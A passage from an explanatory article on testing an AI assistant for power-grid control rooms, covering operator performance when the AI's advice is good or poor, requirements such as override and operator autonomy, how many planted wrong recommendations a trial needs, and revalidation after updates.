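4. Plot the operators' performance against difficulty, with separate results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

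Suppose operators resolve 80% of cases safely without the assistant, regardless of how well it would have performed. The invented results below show why step 4 keeps the groups separate.

| Assistant's performance | Share of cases | Resolved without it | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Mediocre | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Poor | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 86% |

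The average improves by 6 percentage points, but when the assistant performs poorly, operators fail in half of the cases instead of a fifth. A grid company needs more than the average to decide sensibly whether to accept that risk for the gain, reject the assistant, or redesign it.

The graph can also reveal brittleness, which Morey and Rayo describe in Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as a collapse in performance in critical scenarios. For example, performance might fall slowly from one fault to three and then drop sharply at four. Morey and Rayo say the method should also help predict how people and machines will respond to untested scenarios. That is plausible for a fifth fault, but less so for a new kind of problem, such as a false sensor reading, that isn't just a harder version of the tested cases.

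It can be difficult to find enough cases of poor AI performance if the assistant is good. The AI4REALNET project has software agents that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes measures of how well a system recovers from a disturbance. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues concede that joint activity testing requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone.

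### Six requirements for a grid assistant

The table applies these methods to one assistant. All of the thresholds are invented.

| Need | Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The assistant shall show the predicted load on each affected line after each remedy | Answers about future loads when the simulation freezes | 90% correct | Yes |
| Reasons | The assistant shall name the constraint that decided its choice | Decisions when the named constraint is true and when it is false | 90% of right advice accepted; 90% of wrong advice rejected | Mostly |
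| Input data | The assistant shall mark every required input that is missing, out of date or contradicted by another sensor | Planted faults that the screen marks and that operators then identify | 100% marked; 90% identified | Yes, for known faults |
| Override | The assistant shall let the operator replace a remedy at any time before its execution | Time from wrong advice to the start of a working alternative | Before the last time to decide in 95% of trials | Yes |
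| Operator autonomy | The assistant shall evaluate the operator's own plan by the same criteria as its own | Time to get a result; success in drills without the assistant | 30 seconds; a fall of at most 5 percentage points in a year | Partly |
| Dignity | The grid company shall give a reasoned reply to every objection that an operator records | Audit of objections and replies | 95% within 14 days | Only the procedure |

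A test of the reasons might have the assistant reject a switch at substation 9 "because of maintenance" after the crew there has finished. An operator who reads the reason and checks the grid display can see that it is false. A good score would show that operators can use the reasons to catch this kind of error, but not that they understand the assistant in general.

The drills measure whether operators keep their skills, and the 30 seconds measure whether they have a practical way to pursue their own ideas, but neither measures whether the interface steers them. A tester could shuffle the list of plans and see how often operators choose whichever comes first. Even if the order made no difference, operators might follow the assistant because they fear blame. The University of York's guidance suggests checking requirements on autonomy and control by getting feedback on a proposed design. This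 at least reveals objections while the design is still easy to change.

Dignity is the hardest need to measure. The company could reach 95% by sending everyone the same polite paragraph. Interviews may show whether operators feel that anyone takes their objections seriously, but setting a target score for the answers would give managers a reason to press for good ones. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, recommends deciding openly what to measure and what to record as an assumption. The grid company could record "operators feel free to refuse advice" as an assumption and appoint someone outside the line of management to look for evidence against it.

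### How many trials are enough?

If operators reject nine out of ten wrong recommendations, the test has not shown that they meet the 90% threshold, because their true rejection rate could plausibly be as low as 61%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that operators reject at least 90% of wrong recommendations, a tester needs 29 wrong recommendations that are all rejected, or 46 with at most one not rejected.

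The calculation treats the trials as independent, but they aren't if the same person makes several decisions. TenneT had only eight senior operators using GridOptions. If each judged four wrong recommendations, there would be 32 trials, but one operator who never checks the advice could account for four misses. The tester should therefore report each operator's results as well as the total.

Testing takes much longer at realistic error rates. If 5% of the advice is wrong, operators have to judge about 580 recommendations to encounter 29 wrong ones. At five minutes each, that takes 48 hours in the simulator, or six hours for each of eight operators. If only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 2,400 hours. Testers therefore have to plant errors more often than they would occur in service, which probably makes operators more watchful. Spreading a few planted errors over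 a year of ordinary training sessions would reduce this problem.

Planting errors works only for failures that somebody has thought of. The National Academies note that rare failures often arise from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate, and cite a call to keep searching for such failures during operation. Morey and colleagues add that fixing each fault found in a test isn't enough, because every test misses some and a fix can introduce others. They want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from failures nobody expected. One way to do this is to keep some scenarios secret from both designers and operators.

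### Testing again after an update

A pass applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested, in conditions like those of the test. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) concludes that no validation of a method for forecasting grid congestion is permanent, because the method's inputs and settings keep changing, so the framework includes continued monitoring.

An update can make the assistant more accurate but operators' decisions worse. Suppose the old version made most of its mistakes on windy days, and operators learned to check it then. The new version handles wind well but sometimes overlooks maintenance. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but the screen looks the same, so operators still check on windy days and miss more of the mistakes that remain.

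The NRC's rule for modified control rooms is a reasonable starting point for deciding when to repeat validation. It calls for a new validation if a change alters operators' tasks, makes them more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in ways that could harm performance. Minor changes may not need one. An AI assistant should also be validated again if the kinds of mistakes it makes change, even if the screen and the tasks stay the same.

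To find out whether the new version makes mistakes in different situations, the company can run it on a fixed set of recorded cases and compare its advice with the old version's. It can then run the new version on live data without showing operators the results. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes such silent deployment as a way to check local performance. If the mistakes have changed in this way, operators need a briefing and a new test that includes both right and wrong advice.

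Once the new version is in use, routine records of edits, overrides and time on task can show whether operators' behaviour has changed. If overrides fall by half, the advice may have improved or operators may have stopped checking it. The records alone can't show which happened, but planting a few errors in the next training session can show whether operators still check the advice.
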